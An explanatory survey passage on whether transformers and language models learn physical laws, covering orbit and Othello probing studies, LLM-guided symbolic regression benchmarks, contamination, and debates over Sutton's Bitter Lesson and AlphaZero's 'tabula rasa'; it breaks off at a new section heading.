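A planet's mass is an extreme example of something a network doesn't need for predicting the next token. Vafa and colleagues found a milder example in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

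Here the state is the position on the board, and different lists of moves can lead to the same position. This allows a simpler version of the probe. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the transformer on 100 examples, and measured how consistently it gave the same answer for the same board and how well it gave different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, training on 20 million games had not given the transformer any bias towards the board.

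The network was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). Its training only required it to identify which moves were possible, so it didn't need to distinguish boards that allowed the same ones. In an even simpler world, where an object moves along a line of up to five positions, the networks did well with few positions and worse as the number grew.

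However, the transformer had learned something about the board from playing Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained transformer. A probe with random labels misses this kind of knowledge, because knowing which features of a board matter doesn't help a network predict random labels.

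### Coordinates without neighbours

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the 2021 one of the same name, Ziming Liu and three colleagues at Stanford University looked for the cause of the failure on orbits, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each token by an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers that start out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but before training their embeddings are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

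Liu's group used a linear probe to test how well the embeddings in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released encoded the true coordinate. A linear probe fits a single set of weights across many inputs and measures how closely the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers matches some quantity. Here the best weighted sum matched the coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. If the coordinates are spread evenly over the range, the typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

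The Stanford group calls this poor map a "deal breaker", because calculating a force requires the distance, which in turn requires the coordinates. But the network's predicted positions were far more precise than the map. Its later layers must therefore have had better access to the coordinates than a weighted sum of the embeddings suggests. Liu's group concedes that a network could store the map in some nonlinear form.

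To measure how such a map emerges, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth in a sine wave. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the best map was

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A map of the same quality therefore requires about a hundred times as much data with 7,000 bins as with 128. This fits the idea that Vafa and colleagues used too many bins, but the formula doesn't explain the 0.86. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one in ten million instead of 0.14. Liu's group found that the improvement slows markedly in larger experiments, so the formula describes only the small ones.

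### Training on noisy positions

The obvious way to preserve continuity is to give the network the coordinates themselves and have it return numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu's group explains that small errors build up when a network forecasts from its own predictions, as they did with the pendulum videos, and the forecast planet often falls into the Sun or flies off. Bins limit this buildup by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

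The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training, while still requiring the correct next position. The network then learns to recover from errors like its own. The best results came with noise of about 0.1 in each coordinate, on orbits whose average distance ranged from 0.5 to 2. That is half the distance a planet on a circle of radius 1 covers in one step. With less noise the errors still built up, and with more the network could not learn the motion. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, as in the work of Vafa and colleagues.

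### Two positions or a hundred

Continuity and noise made the forecasts accurate, but they did not produce Newton's mechanics. For that, Liu's group had to restrict how far back the network could look. An object moving in a straight line at constant speed covers the same distance in every step, so its next position is twice the current one minus the previous one. Liu, in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, uses this rule as a simpler test of transformers. Gravity adds a correction. If Δt is a short time step, then approximately

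next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The acceleration depends only on the current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. The group trained networks with different context lengths, the number of past positions available to them, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first was the strength and components of the force. The second was the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that gives its orientation and eccentricity.

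| Context length | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network with a short context computes the local gravitational pull, and Liu's group calls it Newtonian. The network with a long context, which they call Keplerian, fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues the curve. The networks differ in degree, since each also contains a fair approximation of the other's quantities. This is unsurprising, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse once the star's mass is known.

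The last column shows that the Keplerian network forecasts more accurately, probably because using a hundred positions averages out errors that remain when using only two. A researcher who hoped that better prediction would lead to better theories, and so selected networks by their forecasts, would choose the one without Newton's force. Physicists prefer Newton's account because it also covers falling apples, tides and three bodies pulling on one another, but none of these were in the training data. For a single planet orbiting a star, an ellipse describes the orbit completely and is easier to use.

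Liu draws a similar conclusion in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*. He compares the transformer to a person who can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any equations, and argues that "world models are not unique" when the training covers only one kind of task. He suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting curves fails. He also suggests making some of a transformer's attention local and leaving the rest free, since strict limits on context would harm other abilities, such as keeping a long video consistent.

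The experiments by Liu's group don't establish his further claim that the transformer in the earlier study was learning Kepler's laws. The group found the ellipse in its own networks, which were trained on continuous coordinates, and tested only the embeddings of the earlier transformer. A network can also learn the shape of an orbit without learning how a planet moves along it. In *Physics 2 -- Transformers fail to maintain physical cosistency for circular motion*, Liu (2026) describes a transformer that followed an object round a circle correctly for a few steps. After that, its predictions stayed close to the circle but jumped from place to place along it. Kepler's second law, which governs a planet's speed along its orbit, rules out such jumps.

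### How minimal the three biases are

Liu's group calls continuity, resistance to noise and a short context "minimal" inductive biases. The conference version, also titled *From Kepler to Newton*, says that these biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is fair for continuity and resistance to noise, which would help with almost any moving object and don't favour one force over another, but the short context is more specific.

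The researchers chose a length of two because they knew that Newton's law is a second-order equation, which specifies acceleration. Someone who didn't know this would have to compare several lengths, and the obvious measure, forecast accuracy, would lead them to the wrong one.

Two positions are also enough only because the group fixed the star at the origin and gave it the same mass in every example. If the star's mass could be anything from 0.5 to 5, as in the earlier study, one planet's path could curve ten times as much as another's with the same two past positions. The network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. In observations six months apart, which made up half of the earlier data, the Earth would appear alternately on opposite sides of the Sun, and two positions would not be enough to determine which way it was going. Liu's group lists its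 use of a single time interval as a limitation.

Because the star's mass never changes, the force in these experiments depends on the planet's position alone, and the network receives that position as an input. There is no mass to infer. For the two components of the force, a high probe score may even be close to automatic. Rearranging the equation above gives

acceleration × (Δt)² = next position − 2 × current position + previous position

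The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output. If some layer keeps all three in a form that a linear probe can read, the probe will find the force there whether or not the network uses it. This explanation doesn't cover the strength of the force, which the probe found equally well even though it is not a weighted sum of positions.

Designing the probes required knowing the answer, since someone had to decide to look for forces and ellipses. Liu's group acknowledges this and adds that the network does not output Newton's equations. Another system would have to search the network's internal numbers for simple relationships.

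Still, this is much less help than was built into the graph network for the solar system, which included masses and Newton's second and third laws. A context of two positions suits any system whose present position and velocity determine its future, including springs and pendulums, and it does not include the inverse-square law. The comparison of context lengths is also a good ablation because it measures the effect on both kinds of knowledge. It shows that one design decision, made by people who knew the order of the equation, largely determined which account of the orbits was easiest to find in the network.

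### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Another objection is that the original transformer already represented the force and the test erased it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and applied a linear probe to one of its later layers. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from the transformer's own computation.

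They also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Its later layers had changed most, and a planet's speed and distance, but not the masses, had become harder to read from the parts that changed most. They think the network overwrote its general knowledge because the fine-tuning data were too narrow to require it. Every star in their copy of the data had the mass of the Sun. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system but is less convincing for the five laws, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew the star masses for that test from the full range of 0.5 to 5.

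The claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is less well supported than the correlation. When Internò and colleagues gave the probe's estimates to PySR, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. It lacks the product of the masses, though the orbits carried no information about at least the planet's mass. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that increases with distance. The probe also did poorly on two real planets, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and errors of about 70 per cent for Uranus.

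Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They argued that a probe shows that information is present in a network, but many quantities may be present, and the probe doesn't show which of them the network relies on. Their own test measures what the network relies on when it learns something new. Both results can therefore be true, because the transformer's internal numbers may contain a good estimate of the force that ordinary fine-tuning fails to use. In that case, the failure is partly due to the method of adaptation. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65, much better than 0.05, so a statement about how the network behaves "when adapted" needs to specify the method.

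### Adding structure to the original design

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but added physics in other ways. Their transformers had about 109 million parameters and trained on 100,000 systems of two bodies with comparable masses. In one version, the network also had to predict each body's angular momentum during training. Angular momentum depends on mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of the forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although the network did not use its estimate of angular momentum when forecasting. In a later comparison, this version beat the plain network in all five training runs, but it beat a network trained on a similar, non-conserved quantity in only three, so it is unclear whether conservation itself helps.

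They also repeated the force test, fine-tuning the whole network on 25 labelled points per orbit. The test is still open to the objection that fine-tuning erases knowledge, but scoring the force's direction separately avoids the problem of the unknown masses, because the direction depends only on where the two bodies are. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Over 16 orbits, the plain transformer averaged 0.337 and the best version averaged 0.544. The best version received each planet's position relative to its star, and an extra training task encouraged its representation of each body to change predictably over time.

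In those coordinates, the force points opposite to the planet's position vector. A cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. Christou and colleagues used only one pretraining run for this comparison. They leave it to later work to test whether the strength of the predicted force scales correctly with mass.

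## Language models that propose equations

The transformers in the orbit experiments trained only on planetary positions. Large language models train on a vast amount of human writing, which almost certainly includes physics textbooks. Several research groups now use these models to suggest formulas, where PySR would randomly change an expression tree.

Language models change the source of the structure. BACON's designers wrote its three rules by hand, and a SINDy user chooses the library of terms, but nobody writes down a language model's preferences among formulas. The model learns them from what people have written on the subject, which includes the law itself if the target is a textbook law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey, presents this knowledge as an alternative to searching blindly through expression trees. It also warns that standard tests often use famous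 equations, which makes it hard to tell discovery from memorization. This problem is called contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains the answer or close variants of it.

### A search guided by text

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, combined a language model with an evolutionary search. Their program works in a loop:

1. The prompt describes the problem in a sentence or two and gives the name and meaning of each variable. It also contains the code for scoring answers and a formula to improve on, at first just a weighted sum of the variables.
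2. The language model writes four new formulas as short Python functions, with blanks for the numerical constants. Shojaee and colleagues call these skeletons.
3. An ordinary numerical optimizer finds the constants that fit the data best, and the program computes the average squared error.
4. The program keeps the formulas that improve on earlier ones, in ten groups that develop separately.
5. It picks two of the stored formulas, favouring accurate and short ones, and puts them into the next prompt as examples.

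The language model proposes the form of a law without receiving any of the measurements, which affect it only through the choice of examples.

The description in the prompt can supply a great deal. One test problem concerned *E. coli* growth, and its prompt named the population density, nutrient concentration, temperature and acidity (pH). Anyone who has read some microbiology will expect growth to peak at a certain temperature and pH, and LLM-SR's formulas included such peaks from early on. PySR received the same data without the biological description. Outside the range of that data, PySR's error was 1.01, about as bad as always guessing the average. LLM-SR's error was 0.026 with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 0.004 with Mixtral. The researchers had invented the equation's temperature and pH terms but deliberately kept the textbook term for nutrients.

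### Answers on the first attempt

Shojaee and colleagues had to invent problems because the usual ones were too easy. On the Feynman equations, LLM-SR reached low errors within 20 rounds, or fewer than 80 formulas, and it often needed only one. For example, one prompt asked for the intensity of light from two interfering sources, given their separate intensities I₁ and I₂ and the phase difference δ. The model's first answer was

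p₀√(I₁I₂) cos δ + p₁I₁ + p₂I₂ + p₃

The textbook law is I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ, so the optimizer only had to set p₀ to 2, p₁ and p₂ to 1, and p₃ to 0.

LLM-SR's first answer for Snell's law already contained the sine and its inverse. The sine came from the language model's training text, whereas BACON's designers had to supply it.

The researchers also measured how strongly Mixtral's prior favoured each equation, given the problem description. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token. Halving the perplexity of a 30-token formula makes the formula 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as probable. The Feynman equations had much lower perplexity than the invented ones. Perplexity is a useful way to inspect a prior that nobody wrote down, but a low value doesn't prove memorization, because a formula can also be predictable when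 the description suggests it.

### Hiding the description

In a more direct test, Shojaee and colleagues removed the description and reran the search on an invented oscillator. They also performed several other ablations on it. The table gives the errors, on the same scale as before, within and outside the period covered by the data.

| Version | Within the period | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
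| Without the description of problem and variables | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| With one-line formulas instead of programs | 0.00003 | 0.004 |
| Without separate fitting of constants | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PySR | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Removing the description made the error about 200 times as large in both columns. On a second oscillator, the error also became about 200 times as large within the period, but only six times as large outside it. Without the description, LLM-SR was only slightly better than PySR at predicting the first oscillator outside the period, so much of its advantage there came from a few sentences of English. The numerical optimizer, which contains no physics, mattered even more than the description.

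This ablation probably understates how much human writing contributes. It hides the subject of the problem, but the language model has still learned from text which kinds of formula people tend to write.

The errors are also weak evidence of whether the program found the law. The oscillator's true acceleration is 0.3 sin t − 0.5v³ − xv − 5xe^(0.5x), where t is time, x position and v velocity. LLM-SR's final formula had the first three terms right but had 5(1 − eˣ) in place of the fourth. For small x the two expressions are nearly equal, since the series for both begin −5x − 2.5x². At x = 4, outside the range of the data, the true term is −148 and the program's is −268.

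Few tests systematically vary this kind of help. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does so with simulated experiments in which the researcher controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives. The agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running an experiment, and respond to the results. *SciGame* (2026) notes that few benchmarks let researchers compare reasoning from prior knowledge alone, reasoning from fixed data, and active experimentation on the same problems. That comparison would show directly how much the data add to what the model already knows.

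### Rewriting the equations

Another approach is to leave the description in and change the equation so that the model can't recite it. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *LLM-SRBench*. For each of 111 problems, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable. The law of gravity, for example, might become a formula for one of the masses, m₁ = Fr²/(Gm₂). For another 128 problems, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. An equation for a chemical reaction might include a standard term such as −kA² and an unusual one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration and k and β are constants.

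The comparison also includes a baseline that received the description but no data, to measure recall. The table shows the percentage of equations that each method recovered with GPT-4o-mini. LaSR adds a language model to PySR.

| Method | Rewritten | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| LLM-SR | 31.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 20.2 |
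| LaSR | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 28.1 |

The 7.2 per cent figure is too low to be a general estimate of recall, because the researchers had already discarded rewritten equations that a language model could solve without data. A better sign of contamination is that the methods did much worse on the rewritten equations, which express the same physics in a less familiar form, than on original Feynman equations of the same length.

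GPT-4o suggested both the standard and the unusual terms in the invented equations, checked whether the resulting equations were new, and graded the answers. Two human experts reviewed the equations, and the researchers' grades matched GPT-4o's on 94.6 per cent of a sample of answers. Still, terms that one language model rates as plausible may be easier for a related model to guess than terms from nature.

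Accuracy was again much higher than recovery. On the materials problems, 88 per cent of LLM-SR's formulas were within 10 per cent of the true value at every test point, but only 20 per cent had the right form. All three language models in the study, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.1, are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores help compare types of problem but don't show what is now possible.

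### Changing the laws of physics

A model that remembers a law and can do algebra can also solve a rewritten version of it. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *NewtonBench* and change the laws themselves. They altered operations or exponents in 12 real laws, including those of Newton, Coulomb, Snell and Hooke, to produce 108 new ones. For example, gravity might fall off with distance to the power 1.5. An easy law is one or two changes away from the real one, and medium and hard laws each add one or two more.

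The agent collects its own data. In the simplest setting, it chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. In the harder settings, the law is part of a larger system, such as an orbiting body, and the agent has to infer the force from the motion. In these settings, the prompt includes the system's other equations.

The alterations keep the agent from reciting the answer, but it can still recall the law's general form. Suppose it guesses that the force is still some power of each mass times some power of the distance. It doubles the distance, and the force falls by a factor of 2.83, which is 2 to the power 1.5. Doubling each mass in turn gives the other two exponents, so four experiments are enough. BACON.3 also changed one variable at a time and also relied on someone having chosen the variables. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench as one of its tests,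 points out that the relevant variables in NewtonBench are already known.

The next table gives the percentage of laws that each agent recovered, ignoring the values of constants. The 2025 scores are from Zheng and colleagues. Yu, Feng and colleagues reported the 2026 scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, where they also tested a procedure called EpiCompass.

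| Agent | Year | All tasks | Easiest setting | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65.4 | 96.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 46.6 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| The same with EpiCompass | 2026 | 60.9 | 92.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 37.7 | 78.7 | 7.4 |
| The same with EpiCompass | 2026 | 53.0 | 90.7 | 17.6 |
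| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2026 | 66.5 | 94.4 | 12.5 |
| The same with EpiCompass | 2026 | 72.1 | 94.4 | 16.7 |

The 2026 models are lightweight, so these figures don't measure what the best models of late 2026 can do. Muse-Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, roughly matched the 2025 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models. The ranking also depends on the test. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse than 3.1 Flash-Lite here but better on a set of chemistry problems, where it recovered 88 per cent of the laws and Flash-Lite recovered 64 per cent.

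No textbook contains the altered laws, so recall alone can't explain these results. GPT-5 found 40 per cent of the hardest laws in the hardest systems, so it must have inferred a good deal from its experiments. However, the data were very clean, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12 to 16 per cent when Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.0001.

Some of the help in these experiments concerned method rather than physics. EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and makes the agent review the whole tree before giving a final answer. This very generic form of supplied structure added 6 to 15 percentage points. In 25 per cent of runs, the plain Flash-Lite agent made claims that its own data did not support, and in 16 per cent it kept a hypothesis after recognizing evidence against it. With EpiCompass, these figures fell to 20 and 10 per cent.

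Access to a code interpreter helped some models and hurt others. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the weaker models needed help with arithmetic, while the stronger ones used the code to fit curves and settled too early for a formula that was good enough. They call their evidence suggestive.

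Choosing among formulas also remains a problem. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested agents on new variants of published formulas, such as a law of earthquake shaking with an added term for energy loss over distance. The agents did not consistently pick the best of the laws they had proposed.

Newer tests supply less of the representation. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) begins with a simulated room containing three movable balls and a grey tile that has no effect. One scene follows ordinary physics, and 14 others each change a single law. In DiscoverPhysics, another test that Yu and colleagues used, agents watch particles move in worlds with unfamiliar physics and submit both a law and an explanation in words. With EpiCompass, Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error fell to a tenth of its previous value, but its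 explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Liu's group found a similar gap between prediction and explanation with planetary orbits.

### Ten forces and an unnamed quantity

These tests change the law but keep the names. In a small experiment reported in an appendix, Vafa and colleagues did the reverse, keeping Newton's law of gravity but calling the force only an "outcome". They told three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that a planet was orbiting a sun at the origin. They gave the models the planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked them to fill in the other 440 values.

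The problem is easy for someone who thinks of gravity's inverse-square law. In the paper's example, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² = 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Another labelled point gives the same product to within a tenth of a per cent. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5. Dividing 0.0212 by this shows that the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The labels determine the combined effect of the masses, so the experiment avoids the main objection to the orbit transformer's five laws.

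Most of the models' predictions were nevertheless poor in all five solar systems tested. These models could surely have stated the inverse-square law if asked, so they seem not to have recognized that it applied. Having a law in the training data is evidently not enough for a model to use it.

The experiment doesn't show how much the missing word mattered, because Vafa and colleagues didn't run a version that included it. The models also had to write out hundreds of numbers, so some of the errors may have been arithmetic mistakes or other slips. Five systems and three models from 2025 are too few to say much about language models in general, especially those of late 2026.

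### Text from before the discovery

Altering a law leaves textbooks that state the original in the training data. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before the discovery and test it on the real law. This would be the proper ablation of a prior learned from text. For Kepler's third law, the training text would have to stop before 15 May 1618. It could include Copernicus's work and Kepler's 1609 book on the ellipse.

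Such an experiment would need careful prompts. A researcher who asks how a planet's period depends on its distance from the Sun has already supplied the two columns of BACON's table. If the researcher then generates a thousand answers and picks out the one with the power 3/2, they are using the known law to score the answers. It would be fairer to ask what regularities there are in the motions of the planets, and the researcher would have to decide in advance how to choose among the answers.

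The training text would need as much care. Modern editions of old books have introductions and footnotes by people who know about later discoveries, and a single misdated scan could contain the law. Far less text survives from before 1618 than today's models train on, so a failure might mean only that the model had too little to learn from.

Testing a model on a later discovery would allow more training text, but that text would come closer to containing the answer. By the time Einstein published special relativity in 1905, for example, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had published much of its mathematics. A model that reached the theory from their papers would have achieved something, but how much would depend on which papers were in its training data.

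### Whose prior is it?

On one view, a prior learned from text is human-supplied structure on an enormous scale. People discovered the laws, chose the notation and wrote the explanations, and training stored much of this in the model before it received any data from the problem. LLM-SR uses a language model fixed in advance, so everything stored in that model counts as supplied structure. By this standard, LLM-SR received more human help than any earlier program in the field.

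On the second view, the prior belongs to the learner, because nobody chose it for the task. The designers of the solar-system network decided to build in Newton's third law, whereas GPT-3.5 learned to favour bell-shaped curves for bacterial growth by applying a general method to text, without anyone at OpenAI deciding that it should. A biology student might learn the same preference from books, and people don't usually deny students credit for a discovery because of what they have read.

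For a textbook law, the first view is better. The second view is right that the method of learning is general, but what the model learned can still be specific. A language model's knowledge would help to find many different laws, but so would a printed list of every law in physics, because it would contain thousands of specific answers. When a model writes down Snell's law on its first attempt, the answer came from people, even though nobody intended to supply it.

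The second view is stronger when the answer is new. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that looks for scaling laws, formulas that predict how an AI model's performance changes with its size or the amount of training data. In every task tested, the agent's formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established ones people had derived. The agent may well have been helped by knowing the established formulas, but it could not have produced better ones just by repeating them.

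## Do general learners need human-supplied structure?

A language model brings a great deal of human knowledge to a problem, although nobody selected that knowledge for the problem. This makes it harder to say what people mean when they claim that a general learner with enough data and computing power needs no human-supplied structure. The table compares eight of the cases so far in the six places where human choice enters. "Supplied" means that the designers fixed the item, and "learned" means that the system worked it out. In the last column, "known law" means that people recognized success by comparing the output with something they already knew, and "rule" means that they used a test that someone could apply without knowing the answer.

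| Case | Quantities | Coordinates, units | Operations | Score | Data | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON, Kepler's third law | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied | known law |
| Schmidt and Lipson, double pendulum | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied, exact form unreported | supplied | rule |
| AI Feynman, law of gravity | supplied | partly learned | supplied | supplied | supplied | known law |
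| SciNet, Mars | supplied | partly learned | partly learned | supplied | supplied | known law |
| Graph network, solar system | partly learned | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied | rule |
| AI-Newton, mechanics | partly learned | supplied | supplied | supplied | supplied | known law |
| Transformer, orbits | supplied | partly learned | partly learned | supplied | supplied | known law |
| LLM-SR, bacterial growth | supplied | supplied | learned, from unreported text | supplied | supplied | rule |

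In all eight cases, people chose the score and the data. The systems differ in how much they worked out about quantities, coordinates and operations, but even there the designers had usually included a place for what the system had to find. The solar-system network learned thirty masses because its design gave each body one adjustable number and divided the force by it. SciNet found the direction of Mars from the Sun because its internal numbers could only grow steadily.

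The number of cells marked "supplied" is a poor measure of human help because the inputs took very different amounts of work to obtain. BACON was given distances from the Sun, which took astronomers centuries to work out, while AI-Newton was given the positions of balls, which can be measured with a ruler. Human help also hasn't declined steadily over time, since the solar-system network of 2022 had more mechanics built into it than Schmidt and Lipson's program of 2009.

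### Three claims under one slogan

"General learners need no human-supplied structure" can mean at least three things:

- A learner needs no structure. It can start with no preferences at all, and the data will do the rest.
- A learner needs only generic structure. Broad preferences, such as smoothness or simplicity, are enough, and they reveal almost nothing about any particular answer.
- A learner needs nothing hand-made for the task. It may need very specific knowledge, but a general method can extract this from enough data with enough computation.

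Learners need some structure because, as Mitchell argued in 1980, a learner with no preferences can repeat its examples but can't predict anything else. Lemos and colleagues make a similar point about theories, writing that there is "no way to 'discover' new theories without imposing *some* constraints", since an equation of motion needs concepts of space and time, and the law of a spring needs some framework of mechanics. This shows that a theory needs such concepts, but not that people have to supply them. A learner might form a concept of time from video, for example.

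The other two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may not support the other. A language model trained on physics textbooks has no part made by hand for Snell's law, but it has already learned the law from the text, so its structure is far from generic. The small transformers in *From Kepler to Newton* are nearly the reverse. Liu's group built fairly generic structure into them, but limited their context to two positions by hand for this task because the group knew the order of Newton's equation.

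### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton points out that AI researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to program in what people know about the subject, but in each field, methods that relied on search or learning, and on much more computation, eventually did better.

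Sutton's explanation is mostly that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Such knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but in the long run it stops helping and even hinders progress, because it complicates the program and makes it less able to use the extra computation. Sutton concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods" for finding structure and leave out their own ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

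Sutton claims that nothing needs to be hand-made for the task. This still allows learners some structure, since search and learning are themselves structure, and he grants that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image. It assumes that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. That is a simple idea about space, so his own example of success contains something that he says people should not build in. Later developments support him on this point, however. Goldblum and colleagues note that vision has been moving towards transformers, the general design that also processes text.

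Sutton's list of things to leave out closely resembles what designers in this field put in. They gave AI-Newton objects and gave the solar-system network symmetries. If he is right, later systems will do without these aids. But his examples differ from law discovery in two ways that matter to the argument.

One difference is the supply of data. A chess program can generate as many games as its computing power allows by playing itself, and recordings of speech are plentiful, but more computation can't provide data on more planets in the solar system. With thirteen planets in the table, a larger search finds more formulas that fit, and choosing among them requires something other than the data.

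The other is the score. Counting wins in a game or errors in a transcript measures what the designers want, so more computation brings a program closer to it. The natural score for a learner of physics is how well it predicts. For planetary orbits, transformers with a long context forecast better but represented the force less accurately, so this score can favour the wrong network, and a larger computer would not correct that choice.

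Language models only partly fit Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". They improve with computation, and people often cite Sutton in support of them. But they also contain a great deal of what people have discovered, and Sutton wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he treated it as an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they also build in human knowledge.

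### AlphaZero and the blank slate

Board games have prompted the most direct debate among researchers about what counts as starting from nothing. In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, and then AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go the same way. Both outplayed the strongest earlier programs. The researchers said that AlphaZero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate, with no knowledge of the games except their rules.

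The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the slate was far from blank. The main items built into the programs were these:

1. The rules. The program could work out which moves were legal, what position each one led to, and who had won.
2. The geometry of the board. Positions reached the network as grids, and its convolutional design assumed that local patterns matter and can occur anywhere on the grid. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board.
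3. Tree search. Before each move, the program explored promising moves, the replies to them and so on, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The search usually chose better than the network alone, and training then adjusted the network to agree with the search.

DeepMind's own results show how much some of these items mattered. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 when the finished network chose moves without it. On the standard rating scale, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. The search, which people had designed, was therefore essential to the program's strength. AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero without using the rotations and reflections, so those were not essential.

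In 2019 DeepMind partly removed the rules too with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of moves and used those predictions in its search. It played as well as AlphaZero. The rules still governed its training, because the game software supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the winner at the end.

Marcus was right to object to the phrase "tabula rasa". DeepMind had shown that a program could learn to play without human games or human advice on strategy, which is a strong result but not the same as learning from a blank slate. However, board games don't support his broader conclusion that AI needs more innate structure. From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero to MuZero, each program had less built in than the last and played at least as well.

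The comparison with physics gives less support to the idea that learners can do without human-supplied structure. The rules of Go correspond to the laws of nature, and strategy corresponds to engineering. AlphaZero was given the rules and learned the strategy. MuZero's task was closer to a physicist's because it had to learn the rules, but it learned them only as a network that predicts rewards, good moves and winners. Nobody could read a rule of chess from that network, much as nobody could read the inverse-square law from the transformer trained on orbits.

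### A preference for short programs

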